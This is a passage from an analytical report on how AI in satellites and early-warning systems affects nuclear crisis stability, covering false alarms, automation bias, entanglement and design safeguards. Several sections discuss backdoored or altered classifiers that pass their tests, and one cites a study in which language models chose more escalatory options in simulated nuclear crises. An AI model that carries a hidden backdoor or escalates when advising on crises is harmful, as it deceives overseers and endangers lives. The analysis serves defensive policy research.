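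2. Within two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's command centre also showed 200 missiles, and soon 220. Senior officers held a threat conference, and Pacific Command launched its airborne command post.
4. NORAD announced that there was no attack, because neither radars nor satellites had detected anything.
5. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended a minute later.

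The minicomputer passed warning data to other command centres. When there were no missiles, it should have sent a string of zeros, but it had begun to insert random 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

After 3 June, engineers changed the software to catch the error if it happened again. On 6 June the revised software missed a similar error, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

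The bomber command took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground are easy to destroy. This was a sensible way to protect the bombers, but Soviet observers would have seen real preparations for war. The Defense Secretary worried about Soviet perceptions and wanted the repairs made with little publicity. He was also determined that repeated false alarms not lead the United States to ignore a real warning.

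NORAD had already reported a large Soviet attack in November 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the report to a technician who mistakenly loaded a training tape, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes it to what was apparently routine testing of an overworked computer. The radars showed no missiles, and officers were sceptical from the beginning because tension between the two countries was low, a response that the arithmetic above supports.

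### Whether AI strengthens these checks

In 1980 the duty officers could see the computer's missile count and the sensors' own indications on the same display. They immediately suspected a false alarm because no sensor indications appeared with the count. A learned model that combined every source into one figure, such as an 83% chance of attack, would hide this kind of disagreement. Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the separate readings on the screen, but an officer with two minutes to decide may look only at the combined figure.

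AI could strengthen other checks. Software could compare every missile count with the sensor records that should support it, which would probably have exposed the faulty minicomputer within seconds, though fixed rules would be enough for this. A learned model could be more useful for recognising reflections and other natural effects, especially since Russia had gathered over 15 years of examples by 2000, according to Forden and colleagues. The model would still be least dependable for effects nobody had recorded, like the one that caused the 1983 alarm.

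Petrov relied mainly on his understanding of how a war would start rather than on the sensor. SIPRI thinks AI is much better at organising data than at judging another state's intentions. It also cites a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did in fictional nuclear crises. These are good reasons to keep an officer in Petrov's position, but one officer is a weak safeguard, because a different officer might have confirmed the launches.

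### Diagnosing a wrong output from the ground

Engineers can't physically inspect a satellite in orbit, so when an onboard model gives a wrong answer, they have to diagnose the fault from the data the satellite sends down. The fault may have affected those data as well.

Radiation is a commonly suspected cause of faulty output, because a charged particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. If a model stores a weight of 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin every output. Flipping the last bit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth, too little to notice. The cause could also be a software error, a scene unlike the training data, or manipulation.

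The operator can test the result by running the same image through its copy of the model on the ground and comparing the satellite's model file with that copy.

| Cause of the wrong output | Ground copy's answer | Onboard model file |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation changed a weight | Correct | Altered |
| An intruder changed the weights on board | Correct | Altered |
| Error in software that both copies use | Wrong | Unaltered |
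| Unfamiliar scene | Wrong | Unaltered |
| Adversarial pattern, or a backdoor planted before launch | Wrong | Unaltered |

Either result could have an innocent or a hostile cause. The number of changed bits can help engineers tell which, since radiation usually flips one or a few, while an intruder would probably change many. But they need a copy of the memory from before anyone restarted the computer. Restarting is often the quickest way to restore service, and it may erase the evidence.

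### Faults that look like sabotage

A solar storm can cause the same symptoms as a cyberattack. In either case, systems may go down, lock up or send false information, James Spann, a scientist at the US weather agency NOAA, says in the Space.com article *Solar storms and cyberattacks can both cause blackouts*.

The article also describes an American exercise, documented in NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025), that tested this problem. Thirty-five government agencies took part on 8 and 9 May 2024. In one scenario, NOAA and the Air Force reported a severe solar flare and radio burst, but another agency suggested that a cyberattack might have caused the radio disruption. The agencies were all on the same side, and no enemy was trying to confuse them.

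Mistaking a fault for an attack matters more in a crisis. Suppose a satellite has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day and a 0.01% chance of an attack that looks the same. If the satellite fails, the chance that an attack caused the failure is about 1%. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1%, this figure rises to 50%. If a solar storm has also raised the chance of a fault to 10%, it falls to about 9%. Officials who don't know about the storm could therefore greatly overestimate the chance that an attack was the cause.

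A solar storm can also make many satellites manoeuvre at once. In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in two decades thickened the upper atmosphere, and thousands of satellites began to manoeuvre to regain height lost to drag. A detection model trained on data from quiet periods could have flagged many of these manoeuvres as suspicious.

According to a 2018 presentation by Engell, finding the true cause of a satellite anomaly requires people who know the satellite's hardware, software and design, and the history of its parts. Secrecy can keep these specialists from working together, since a commercial engineer may not have permission to see military data and a military analyst may not know the company's design. But at a 2016 meeting, specialists did trace a NASA spacecraft's trouble to a failed capacitor.

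Attribution takes longer still, because investigators must first rule out a fault, which nobody has done conclusively for ROSAT, and then identify the attacker. Reese and Nemr describe an attack that would make this harder, in which false telemetry leads technicians to fire a thruster and lose their own spacecraft. The records would then show that the operator's own staff gave the command that caused the loss.

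A government in a crisis may have to respond long before such an investigation ends. Waiting may leave it open to a second attack, but if it blames its rival too early, it may retaliate for a malfunction, such as a failed capacitor.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice even when it is right. Puscas warns in the 2023 UN report *AI and International Security* that relying on AI too much or too little could cause escalation.

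Military history includes errors of both kinds. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faulty automated identification by American Patriot air-defence systems contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

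Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The aircraft were partly hidden, and each person had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a little more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. This suggests that slight familiarity is riskier than none, but the figures include changes from wrong to right. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would score 50%, so taking advice could be reasonable.

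Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
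| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets were clearly less likely to accept bad advice, although their 3.9% represents only 20 trials. It's less clear that their training was responsible, because they were already much better at the task (77% of practice rounds correct, against 52%) and took part three years later, when people had more experience of AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military at present.

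The high rates for rejecting correct advice probably overstate distrust of AI. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four in nine rounds came with AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy trials with advice across all cadets. The percentages are based on 516 trials, so they seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with them were counted as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

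Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but only 4.6% when they heard that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying on testing to decide whom to trust is normally sensible, but it would offer no protection against a backdoored model, which passes its tests and could truthfully be described as extensively tested.

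The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, which matter most for a missed attack. Analysts may stop checking satellite images themselves if the model has flagged nothing for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A consistently accurate warning model could therefore leave its operators badly prepared if someone deceives it.

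### Less time to decide

SIPRI's 2025 analysis argues that AI can raise nuclear risk even when it has no role in nuclear weapons. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders may have less time to interpret events and more reason to accept a recommendation they can't check. The danger is greatest for states, such as Russia and the United States, that can launch nuclear weapons on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. France has no such policy or capability. China and India normally store their warheads away from the launchers, so they would need longer to act on a mistake.

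This argument is based on how such systems work, not on measured decision times. AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose it cuts the time analysts need to assess a warning from eight minutes to two. Leaders then gain six minutes to decide, unless commanders set the deadline six minutes earlier or the enemy's faster weapons arrive six minutes sooner.

Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike forces (those that could survive an attack and retaliate), the less likely it is to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. A state with submarines that an enemy can't find, for example, can wait to see whether reported missiles are real and still be able to retaliate.

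### When confirmation by satellite and radar fails

The usual reply to fears about false warnings is that no state should trust a satellite warning until radar confirms it. American planners call this dual phenomenology, because the two sensors detect different physical effects. The satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and the radar detects radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud doesn't affect a radar, and neither does an altered infrared image. The reply is strong, and the fact that radars detected no missiles helped expose the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

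Confirming a warning takes time, however. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, because a radar can't detect missiles until they rise above the horizon. For the first 15 minutes or so, operators can't tell from a blank radar screen whether the attack is real. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have much less time to check a warning with a second sensor.

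A state's early-warning radar may also be out of action. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike a Russian early-warning radar. A state that loses a radar has to choose between trusting its satellites alone and waiting for impact. If it suspects that someone has also made its satellites give false readings, it may find the timing of the radar's loss suspicious.

Checking one sensor against another doesn't help much if the data from both pass through the same computer. In 1980, a faulty minicomputer showed missiles that neither the radars nor the satellites had detected. An intruder who controlled the software that combines the sensors' data could make the sensors appear to agree. Officers can guard against this by telephoning the radar station, if the station still has its own display and the line works.

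Radars also produce false warnings. On 3 October 1979, an American radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A satellite is unlikely to produce an unrelated false warning at the same moment, but both sensors can correctly detect a real rocket that isn't part of an attack. When a Norwegian research rocket put Russian forces on alert in 1995, a second sensor could have confirmed the launch but not its purpose.

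Requiring both sensors to agree also makes it easier to hide an attack, because the enemy has to defeat only one sensor. If two independent sensors each detect 99% of attacks, the pair confirms about 98%. If the enemy can blind the radar half the time, the share confirmed falls to about 49%.

The rule also covers only missile warning. If a model indicates that troops are massing at a border, or a communications satellite suddenly stops working, there may be no second sensor and no agreed procedure for finding one. Officials could ask for another image or call the operator, but nothing requires them to wait for the answer before putting their own forces on alert.

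## Which attacks states treat as escalatory

A government can know that a rival attacked its satellite and still misjudge why. This mistake could be very dangerous if the satellite both supports a conventional war and warns of nuclear attack. The attacker may care only about the conventional war, while the victim worries first about losing its warning of a nuclear attack.

### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

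Entanglement is the use of the same systems for nuclear and non-nuclear missions, so that an attack on one mission threatens the other. The Carnegie Endowment uses the word more broadly, for example to include missiles that can carry nuclear or non-nuclear warheads. Satellites matter here because some are part of a state's nuclear command and warning system.

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that non-nuclear attacks on such systems could start a nuclear war that neither side intended. James Acton, who studies nuclear policy at Carnegie, gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*:

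1. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles on their way to the United States. They also detect conventional missiles aimed at targets in a region, which gives local missile defences time to prepare.
2. During a conventional war in Europe, Russia attacks the satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past those defences.
3. The United States loses part of its nuclear warning and concludes that Russia is preparing for nuclear war.

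The United States might then put its nuclear forces on alert, and Russian leaders who had planned only a conventional attack would have to decide what the alert meant.

Acton calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window". A state that is losing its warning satellites may believe it has only a short time left to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons or shoot them down, and may act before it runs out.

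To illustrate the first mechanism, suppose American leaders put the chance of an imminent Russian nuclear strike at 2%, and think there is an 80% chance that Russia would attack the satellites if it were planning one. How much an attack on the satellites should change their 2% estimate depends on how likely Russia would be to attack them in a purely conventional war.

| Chance of the same attack in a purely conventional war | Chance that a nuclear strike will follow |
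|---:|---:|
| 1% | 62% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 2% |

Entanglement therefore also makes the misreading less likely, because the more useful a satellite is in a conventional war, the weaker an attack on it is as evidence of nuclear plans. But this helps only if the victim's leaders know how useful the satellite is. Leaders who think of their warning satellites as purely nuclear would be in the first row.

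Losing the satellites also makes the mistake harder to correct. Leaders who put the chance of a strike at 8% can no longer be reassured by the absence of a satellite warning, so they have to wait until radars would have detected any missiles.

The argument is about how states perceive attacks, and for a long time almost everyone in the debate was American. This is partly why the Carnegie Endowment brought in teams from Russia and China. Any of the three countries could misread an attack in this way, because the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* describes all three nuclear command systems as increasingly vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. No state is publicly known to have attacked another's warning satellites in a war, so the argument has not been tested directly.

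### SIPRI's four parameters

Acton's argument concerns one kind of target, but *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju 2025), a SIPRI paper, offers a more general way to judge how escalatory an attack on a space system would seem. It distinguishes an attack's effects on the system from its consequences for people and the environment.

| Parameter | What makes an attack seem more escalatory |
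|---|---|
| Target | It serves nuclear forces, or it stands on the victim's territory |
| Capability | The attacker uses a nuclear weapon, or a weapon that physically hits the satellite |
| Effects | The damage is permanent, comes at a critical moment or spreads to other countries |
| Consequences | People die, essential services fail, or debris and radiation pollute an orbit |

Raju argues that a physical strike on another state's satellite could be extremely escalatory, partly because no state has ever carried one out, so nobody knows how the victim would respond. The missiles that can reach satellites also resemble those used for missile defence, so the victim might also see the strike as a demonstration of missile defence ability.

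Raju doesn't weight the parameters, leaving each government to decide how much each one matters in its circumstances. They are useful as a checklist but can't be used to predict a state's response.

### Jamming a commercial link and altering a warning classifier

Two hypothetical attacks show how the checklist works. In the first, an army jams the link between a company's communications satellite and its customers. In the second, an intruder alters the model that classifies an early-warning satellite's heat readings as missile launches or harmless sources. Publicly described early-warning software follows fixed rules, so the learned model in the second example may not exist yet.

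| Parameter | Jamming a commercial link | Altering a warning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A company's satellite, perhaps with military customers | Part of a nuclear warning system |
| Capability | Radio noise | Computer intrusion |
| Effects | Obvious at once, and over when the jamming stops | Possibly invisible until somebody launches a missile |
| Consequences | Anything from slow internet to a failed emergency call | None at first, then perhaps a missed attack or a false alarm |

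A very sensitive target can outweigh all the other entries in the table, so counting the mild entries is a bad way to use it. By that count, the second attack would look almost as safe as the first, because nothing explodes and nobody is hurt at the outset. But Raju thinks an attack by any means on a nuclear command system would be extremely escalatory, because the victim may see it as an attack on the nuclear forces themselves.

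Jamming isn't always mild either. Starshield is the American government's military version of SpaceX's Starlink service. According to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*, Starshield satellites can pass data by laser to ordinary Starlink satellites, which send it to the ground. An army that jams a link it believes is commercial may therefore be interfering with the American military.

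A learned classifier makes Acton's problem worse because the victim can't easily tell which launches an altered model will miss. If an intruder alters the model so that it misses only short-range conventional missiles, engineers can't confirm that limit by inspecting the changed weights. Testing the model on long-range launches wouldn't settle the question either, because even a backdoored model would probably recognise the launches used in the test. The attacker may have wanted only a conventional advantage, but the victim can't rule out that the model would also miss a nuclear attack.

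This attack would arguably still be less dangerous than destroying the satellite. The sensor would keep working, and engineers could load a clean copy of the model or go back to fixed rules, perhaps within hours. A government that found the change in peacetime might quietly repair the model and treat the attack as espionage.

How escalatory a change to a file seems depends a lot on when the victim finds it. Operators are likely to search hardest for intrusions when a crisis begins, so they may then find something an intelligence service planted two years earlier. Unless they have good records of when the file changed, it will look like preparation for an attack.

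### Why non-kinetic attacks are not always mild

A kinetic attack destroys its target by hitting it. Jamming, spoofing, dazzling and cyberattack are non-kinetic, and military writers often treat them as less escalatory. In the 2025 CNA study of China, Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi say that reversible attacks may be harder to deter because they are cheap and less likely to escalate a conflict.

Raju, whose view is closer to the victim's, thinks that even temporary, non-kinetic attacks can be extremely destabilising. An attacker who dazzles a warning satellite for half an hour knows that it will recover, but the victim finds this out only when the half hour is over. By then, an intercontinental missile launched when the dazzling began could have arrived.

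Non-kinetic attacks can also kill people. False navigation signals could misdirect an aircraft that depends on them. Electrical grids increasingly rely on GNSS for precise timing, so interference could cause widespread power cuts.

Some kinetic attacks may do much less military harm than others. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites, so shooting down one would remove less than 0.01% of the network. Pollpeter and colleagues think that an attack on a single satellite in a large constellation may seem less escalatory for this reason, but that one that destroyed a large part of the constellation would not. The main objection is that shooting down even one satellite creates debris. Missiles aimed at a launch site or ground station create no debris in orbit, but they strike a country's own territory and may kill its people.

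### What Russia has said

Russia's official statements are vaguer than the commentary on them. In September 2022 its delegation told a UN working group that Western civilian satellites used for military purposes in Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation. According to Raju, this was the first time a party to a conflict had explicitly threatened such systems in a multilateral forum. In that statement, Russia didn't say whether it would jam the satellites, hack them or shoot them down.

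In September 2024 President Putin drew a "red line" at Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia with Western missiles. He argued in part that such missiles depend on Western satellites for targeting, so the countries that supplied them would be joining the war. Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia that November, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

Russia's new nuclear doctrine, published on 19 November 2024, lists several conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is enemy action against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The clause doesn't mention satellites, and it doesn't specify a weapon, so a cyberattack could meet the condition. It allows Russia to consider nuclear use but doesn't require it.

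Raju reads the clause as covering radars and satellites that warn of missile attack. This is sensible, because Russia could not launch its missiles on warning without them. A broader reading would be harder to defend, because the doctrine covers only facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. A 2017 Russian law classes the whole space sector as critical infrastructure, but a commercial imaging satellite would not normally meet the doctrine's narrower condition.

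The 2020 version of the doctrine contained almost the same clause, so the clause is poor evidence that Russia became more sensitive about its warning systems in 2024.

### How analysts read Russia and China

*Exploring Factors for U.S.-Russia Crisis Stability in Space* (Tretter, 2025), a RAND survey of open Russian writing on space from 1960 onwards, found that some Russian analysts fear an American attack that would use space systems to destroy Russia's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. They also worry about threats to the satellites that support those forces. The survey shows that some people who write about strategy have these fears, but it is weaker evidence of what Putin and his generals believe.

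Tretter also found that Russian thinkers are fairly confident that they can control escalation and prevent it from happening by accident. This confidence is dangerous alongside the first belief, which gives Russia a reason to attack early, because it makes an early attack seem safer than it is. In Acton's example, planners with this confidence might attack American warning satellites for conventional reasons without worrying much about how Washington would interpret the attack.

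Less official text is available for China. Pollpeter and colleagues note that neither the United States nor China has made clear whether it would destroy the other's satellites in a war, so they rely more on Chinese military writing and theories of deterrence. Researchers in the Chinese armed forces regard space capabilities as more usable than other kinds of military power and believe that American forces rely heavily on satellites. China might therefore decide that the military gain from attacking those satellites was worth the risk.

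The study examines ten factors and concludes that only two, the overall military balance and China's growing dependence on satellites, are likely to help the United States deter such attacks. Its findings on some of the other eight rest on thin evidence. For example, Pollpeter and colleagues predict that a dissatisfied China will be harder to deter, based on prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they feel they are losing. The theory comes from research on individual choices, and a government that resents the international order may still be cautious about a war with a nuclear power.

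The CNA study reaches the same conclusion as Acton about missile-warning satellites. China might attack American ones to help its conventional missiles get through, and this could increase nuclear instability even if China did not intend it. The study suggests that an American threat to retaliate against China's warning satellites might deter the attack. If it did not, carrying out the threat would leave both countries without part of their nuclear warning.

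UN votes are another source of official views. In 2022, 155 states supported a resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Raju takes this as a sign that most states would see such a test as extremely escalatory. But some states may have voted for it mainly to reduce debris, and Russia and China both voted against it.

### How governments have responded

Governments have responded to past attacks much less strongly than these fears suggest. After the 2022 attack on Viasat's modems, which also cut off customers in countries not at war, several states condemned the attack and blamed Russia for it. Raju finds that states have answered this and other non-kinetic attacks only with political measures, mostly statements. No state has publicly invoked Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which lets a state ask for consultations about harmful interference, although Raju thinks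 it arguably covers the Viasat attack.

It's hard to know how much to infer from the Viasat case. Western governments were already imposing heavy sanctions on Russia and sending weapons to Ukraine because of the invasion, so a separate punishment for the attack on the modems would have been hard to notice.

GNSS interference around the Baltic is a clearer case because Russia was not at war with the countries affected. In 2024, jamming prevented aircraft that needed GPS from reaching an Estonian airport, and Finland, Norway, Poland and Sweden also reported interference. Experts attributed the interference to Russia. It continued in 2025, when Sweden and five neighbours complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization. These countries have protested but not used force, even though the interference affects civilian aircraft and all of them are NATO members or close partners.

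Raju thinks this mild response is risky because states may come to regard such attacks as permissible. An attacker who has jammed commercial signals for years without punishment could assume that attacking a warning satellite's link is also acceptable.

The strongest evidence of restraint comes from May 2024, when Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radars. Under SIPRI's parameters, these attacks should have ranked among the most escalatory, because they were physical and targeted part of Russia's nuclear deterrent on Russian soil. Russia's 2020 doctrine, then in force, allowed nuclear use after attacks on facilities needed for a nuclear response, but Russia didn't use nuclear weapons. American officials were alarmed enough to caution Ukraine, so even close partners disagreed about how dangerous the attacks were.

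Russia's threat against commercial satellites was partly tested in February 2026, when SpaceX blocked Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using in Ukraine. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, Russian forces had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, then began sending terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites to the front. The Russian defence ministry had not commented when the American television station KEYT reported on the outages. Russia evidently preferred finding a substitute to attacking a network of thousands of satellites owned by an American company.

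The Iran war of 2026 is harder to use as evidence of what states treat as escalatory. Poirier reports that a Hezbollah missile destroyed SES ground stations in Israel and that hackers claimed attacks on Space42 and Arabsat, but gives much less information about how governments responded. Israel was already fighting Hezbollah, so even a severe Israeli response would not show that the attack on the ground stations had made any difference.

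### The Starlink slowdown in Ukraine

The loss of satellite service that disrupted Ukraine's drones in October 2026 was probably not an attack. On 13 and 14 October, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield terminals lost their connection when they moved faster than about 160 km/h, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Interceptor drones were the most affected because they have to fly fast enough to catch Russian attack drones.

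Early reports disagreed about how long the Starlink disruption lasted. Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) relayed a 15 October statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that the system was working again. A person in the ministry said the same day that moving terminals worked only up to 160 km/h. The ministry announced on 24 October that connections were stable at more than 400 km/h.

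A deliberate restriction fits these facts better than jamming does. Jamming normally weakens with distance from the jammer, so it would be unlikely to produce the same speed limit in many places. Press reports also agree that somebody ordered the slowdown, but they disagree about who. Banco and Slattery (2026) cite two American officials and a Western one in their Reuters report, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, gave the order himself. Musk says only the American military or the president can restrict Starshield, and President Trump denies having done so.

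*What Starlink Restrictions in Ukraine Reveal About Europe's Space Sovereignty* (Jewett, 2026), a Via Satellite podcast description dated 9 November, still discussed the October slowdown. Three days later, President Zelensky reported the same speed limit along the whole front. *Výpadky Muskovej satelitnej siete komplikujú zostreľovanie ruských dronov, SpaceX obmedzenia popiera* (24hod.sk, 2026) reports that SpaceX said it had changed nothing. The cause of this second disruption remains unknown. *Az ukránok szerint megint korlátozzák a Starshieldet* (444, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to investigate.

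Ukraine responded by asking Washington for help and testing its own guidance system. This is weak evidence of how a state would respond to an enemy, since Ukraine could hardly retaliate against the country that supplied the service. The episode is better evidence of how difficult attribution can be. Ukraine was dealing with a friendly government and a company it could contact, and journalists were questioning officials in both capitals, but it still couldn't establish who had limited its satellite links. A government that suffered a similar loss during a crisis with a rival would have much less help finding out who was responsible.

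Companies can also make a conflict less predictable by restricting satellite service, even when no one attacks their satellites. In 2023 Musk said that SpaceX had refused to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because doing so would have made the company complicit in a major escalation. An army that loses its connection has to work out whether the enemy, the company or the company's government is responsible.

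### How far the restraint carries over

On an optimistic reading, governments are much harder to provoke than theories of escalation assume. They have tolerated years of jamming and hacking, and a nuclear power did not use its nuclear weapons after drones hit part of its warning system during a war. Leaders seem to judge an attack by everything else they know about the enemy. In a long conventional war, they also have an obvious explanation for the attack, as in the last row of the calculation about Acton's example.

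The pessimistic reading starts from the fact that none of the cases combined an attack on nuclear warning systems with a nuclear power on each side. The misreading Acton describes requires both.

| Case | Attack on a nuclear warning system | Nuclear power on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | No | Partly, because it affected NATO countries |
| Baltic interference | No | Yes, through NATO |
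| Russian radars, 2024 | Yes | No |
| SES ground stations, 2026 | No | No |
| Acton's example | Yes | Yes |

The radar attacks are the closest case, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could have mistaken them for preparations for a nuclear strike only if it believed the United States was behind them. There were also only two attacks. If the chance of a nuclear response to each had been 30%, there would still have been a 49% chance (0.7²) that Russia held back both times. Two attacks without a nuclear response are strong evidence only against a chance above about 78% per attack, and they came so close together that they hardly count as separate tests.

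Tretter supports the pessimistic reading of Russia. She accepts that Russia has been more restrained in space than many people expected, but thinks it would probably behave differently in a war with NATO. She sees no sign that the invasion of Ukraine has changed Russia's willingness to take risks, and some sign in recent Russian writing that it is growing. Her judgement is based on military texts, which often discuss plans that leaders never adopt.

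States seem likely to treat attacks on missile-warning satellites as escalatory, but unlikely to treat attacks on almost any other satellite system that way. Commercial links, GNSS signals and image classifiers are the kinds of targets that states have repeatedly seen attacked without escalating in response. That record gives little reason to expect the same tolerance in a crisis between nuclear powers if one of them finds that somebody has interfered with its missile warning.

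There are no known attacks on warning satellites, perhaps because states fear the response. If Russia has left American warning satellites alone because it expects severe retaliation, then deterrence has worked, and the lack of known attacks does not show that one would be safe. Deterrence could fail to prevent a secret change to a classifier, because an attacker who expects never to be discovered has no retaliation to fear.

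## Design choices and agreements that could reduce the danger

If the threat of retaliation does not deter an attacker, operators and governments can still make an attack less useful or its effects harder to misread. A measure improves crisis stability if it lowers the gain from striking first or the chance that leaders misunderstand what has happened, though some measures lower one and raise the other.

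### Fallbacks to fixed rules

A fallback is a simpler program that takes over when a learned model behaves oddly. For example, engineers building a missile-tracking model could also write rules about how fast a missile can fly and how sharply it can turn. If the model reported a track that broke those rules, the software would switch to an older tracker that uses the rules alone.

The fallback lowers the gain from striking first. In the earlier threshold model, reliance on fragile AI raised the harm of being struck first from 100 to 160, which lowered the threshold for striking from 40% to 25%. If the fallback prevented two thirds of the extra harm, the total would be 120 and the threshold 33%.

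An enemy could also exploit the switch to the older program. If the learned tracker can follow 300 missiles and the older one only 50, an enemy who plans to launch 200 only has to make the learned tracker look faulty to trigger a switch to one that can't follow them all. Designers could show operators both programs' outputs and let them choose, but operators may not have time to compare them. Fixed rules can also be fooled, as the false fires in the Firefly experiment showed, which limits how well a fallback prevents misreading.

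Early-warning systems still used fixed rules in 2024, according to SIPRI, so states could fairly cheaply keep those programs when they add learned models. The main cost would be upkeep, because engineers must keep testing the old program and crews must keep practising with it. No state is publicly known to have promised to keep one.

### Different models in one constellation

In the earlier calculation, splitting a constellation between two models cut the chance of losing every satellite from 10% to 1% but raised the chance of losing at least half. That calculation assumed the two models' flaws were independent, but models trained on the same images or fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may share a flaw.

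Suppose each model still has a 10% chance of failing, but there is a 4% chance of a flaw that both share. Each model then has a 6.25% chance of a separate flaw, and the chance of losing the whole constellation is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 4.4%

A second model more than halves the risk but gives much less protection than the 1% figure suggests. To get the full benefit, an operator has to vary the training data as well as the network's design.

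Using different models across a constellation lowers the gain from a first strike if there are satellites to spare. It can also help prevent misreading, because analysts have a reason to look again when two models disagree about the same scene. However, operators have to train, test and update two models instead of one, which is probably why none is publicly known to have adopted this as protection against attack.

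### Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions

If one set of satellites warned only of nuclear attack and another supported conventional forces, an enemy could attack the second set without threatening the first. The enemy would also have much less reason to attack the nuclear-warning satellites in a conventional war, but an attack on them would look far more alarming.

The calculation for Acton's example, in which leaders initially see a 2% chance of an imminent nuclear strike, shows both effects. In this table, separation cuts the chance of an attack on the warning satellites during a purely conventional war from 20% to 1%.

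| | Shared satellites | Separate satellites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a conventional war includes an attack on nuclear warning | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a nuclear strike, as leaders see it after the attack | 8% | 62% |

Leaders who put their nuclear forces on alert whenever the chance was above 5% would do so wrongly in 20% of conventional wars with shared satellites and in only 1% with separate ones. Leaders who waited until the chance was above 50% would never do so with shared satellites, but would in 1% of wars with separate ones. Separation therefore helps most when leaders would alert their forces at a low probability.

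Separating nuclear from conventional satellites has a less certain effect on the gain from striking first. An enemy that wants a nuclear war would know exactly which satellites to hit. Separation may also make the enemy more willing to attack the conventional satellites, which are no longer protected by a nuclear role.

Putting nuclear and conventional missions on separate satellites is also expensive, since a state has to build and launch a second set. The American warning satellites in Acton's example serve both missions. A state could spend less by separating only the software for the two missions on the same satellite, but an enemy who destroyed or dazzled the satellite would still disable both.

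### Human control over the use of force

Requiring a person to approve any use of force gives that person a chance to catch a model's mistake. But it does not make satellites more resilient, and it can make the communication link to that person a target. If an armed satellite cannot fire without approval from the ground, an enemy may only need to jam its radio to stop it from firing.

China and the United States have gone further on limiting AI in nuclear command than on most other measures. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that they agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House statement at the time was narrower, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would allow a machine-learning model to supply the warning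 on which a president bases the decision.

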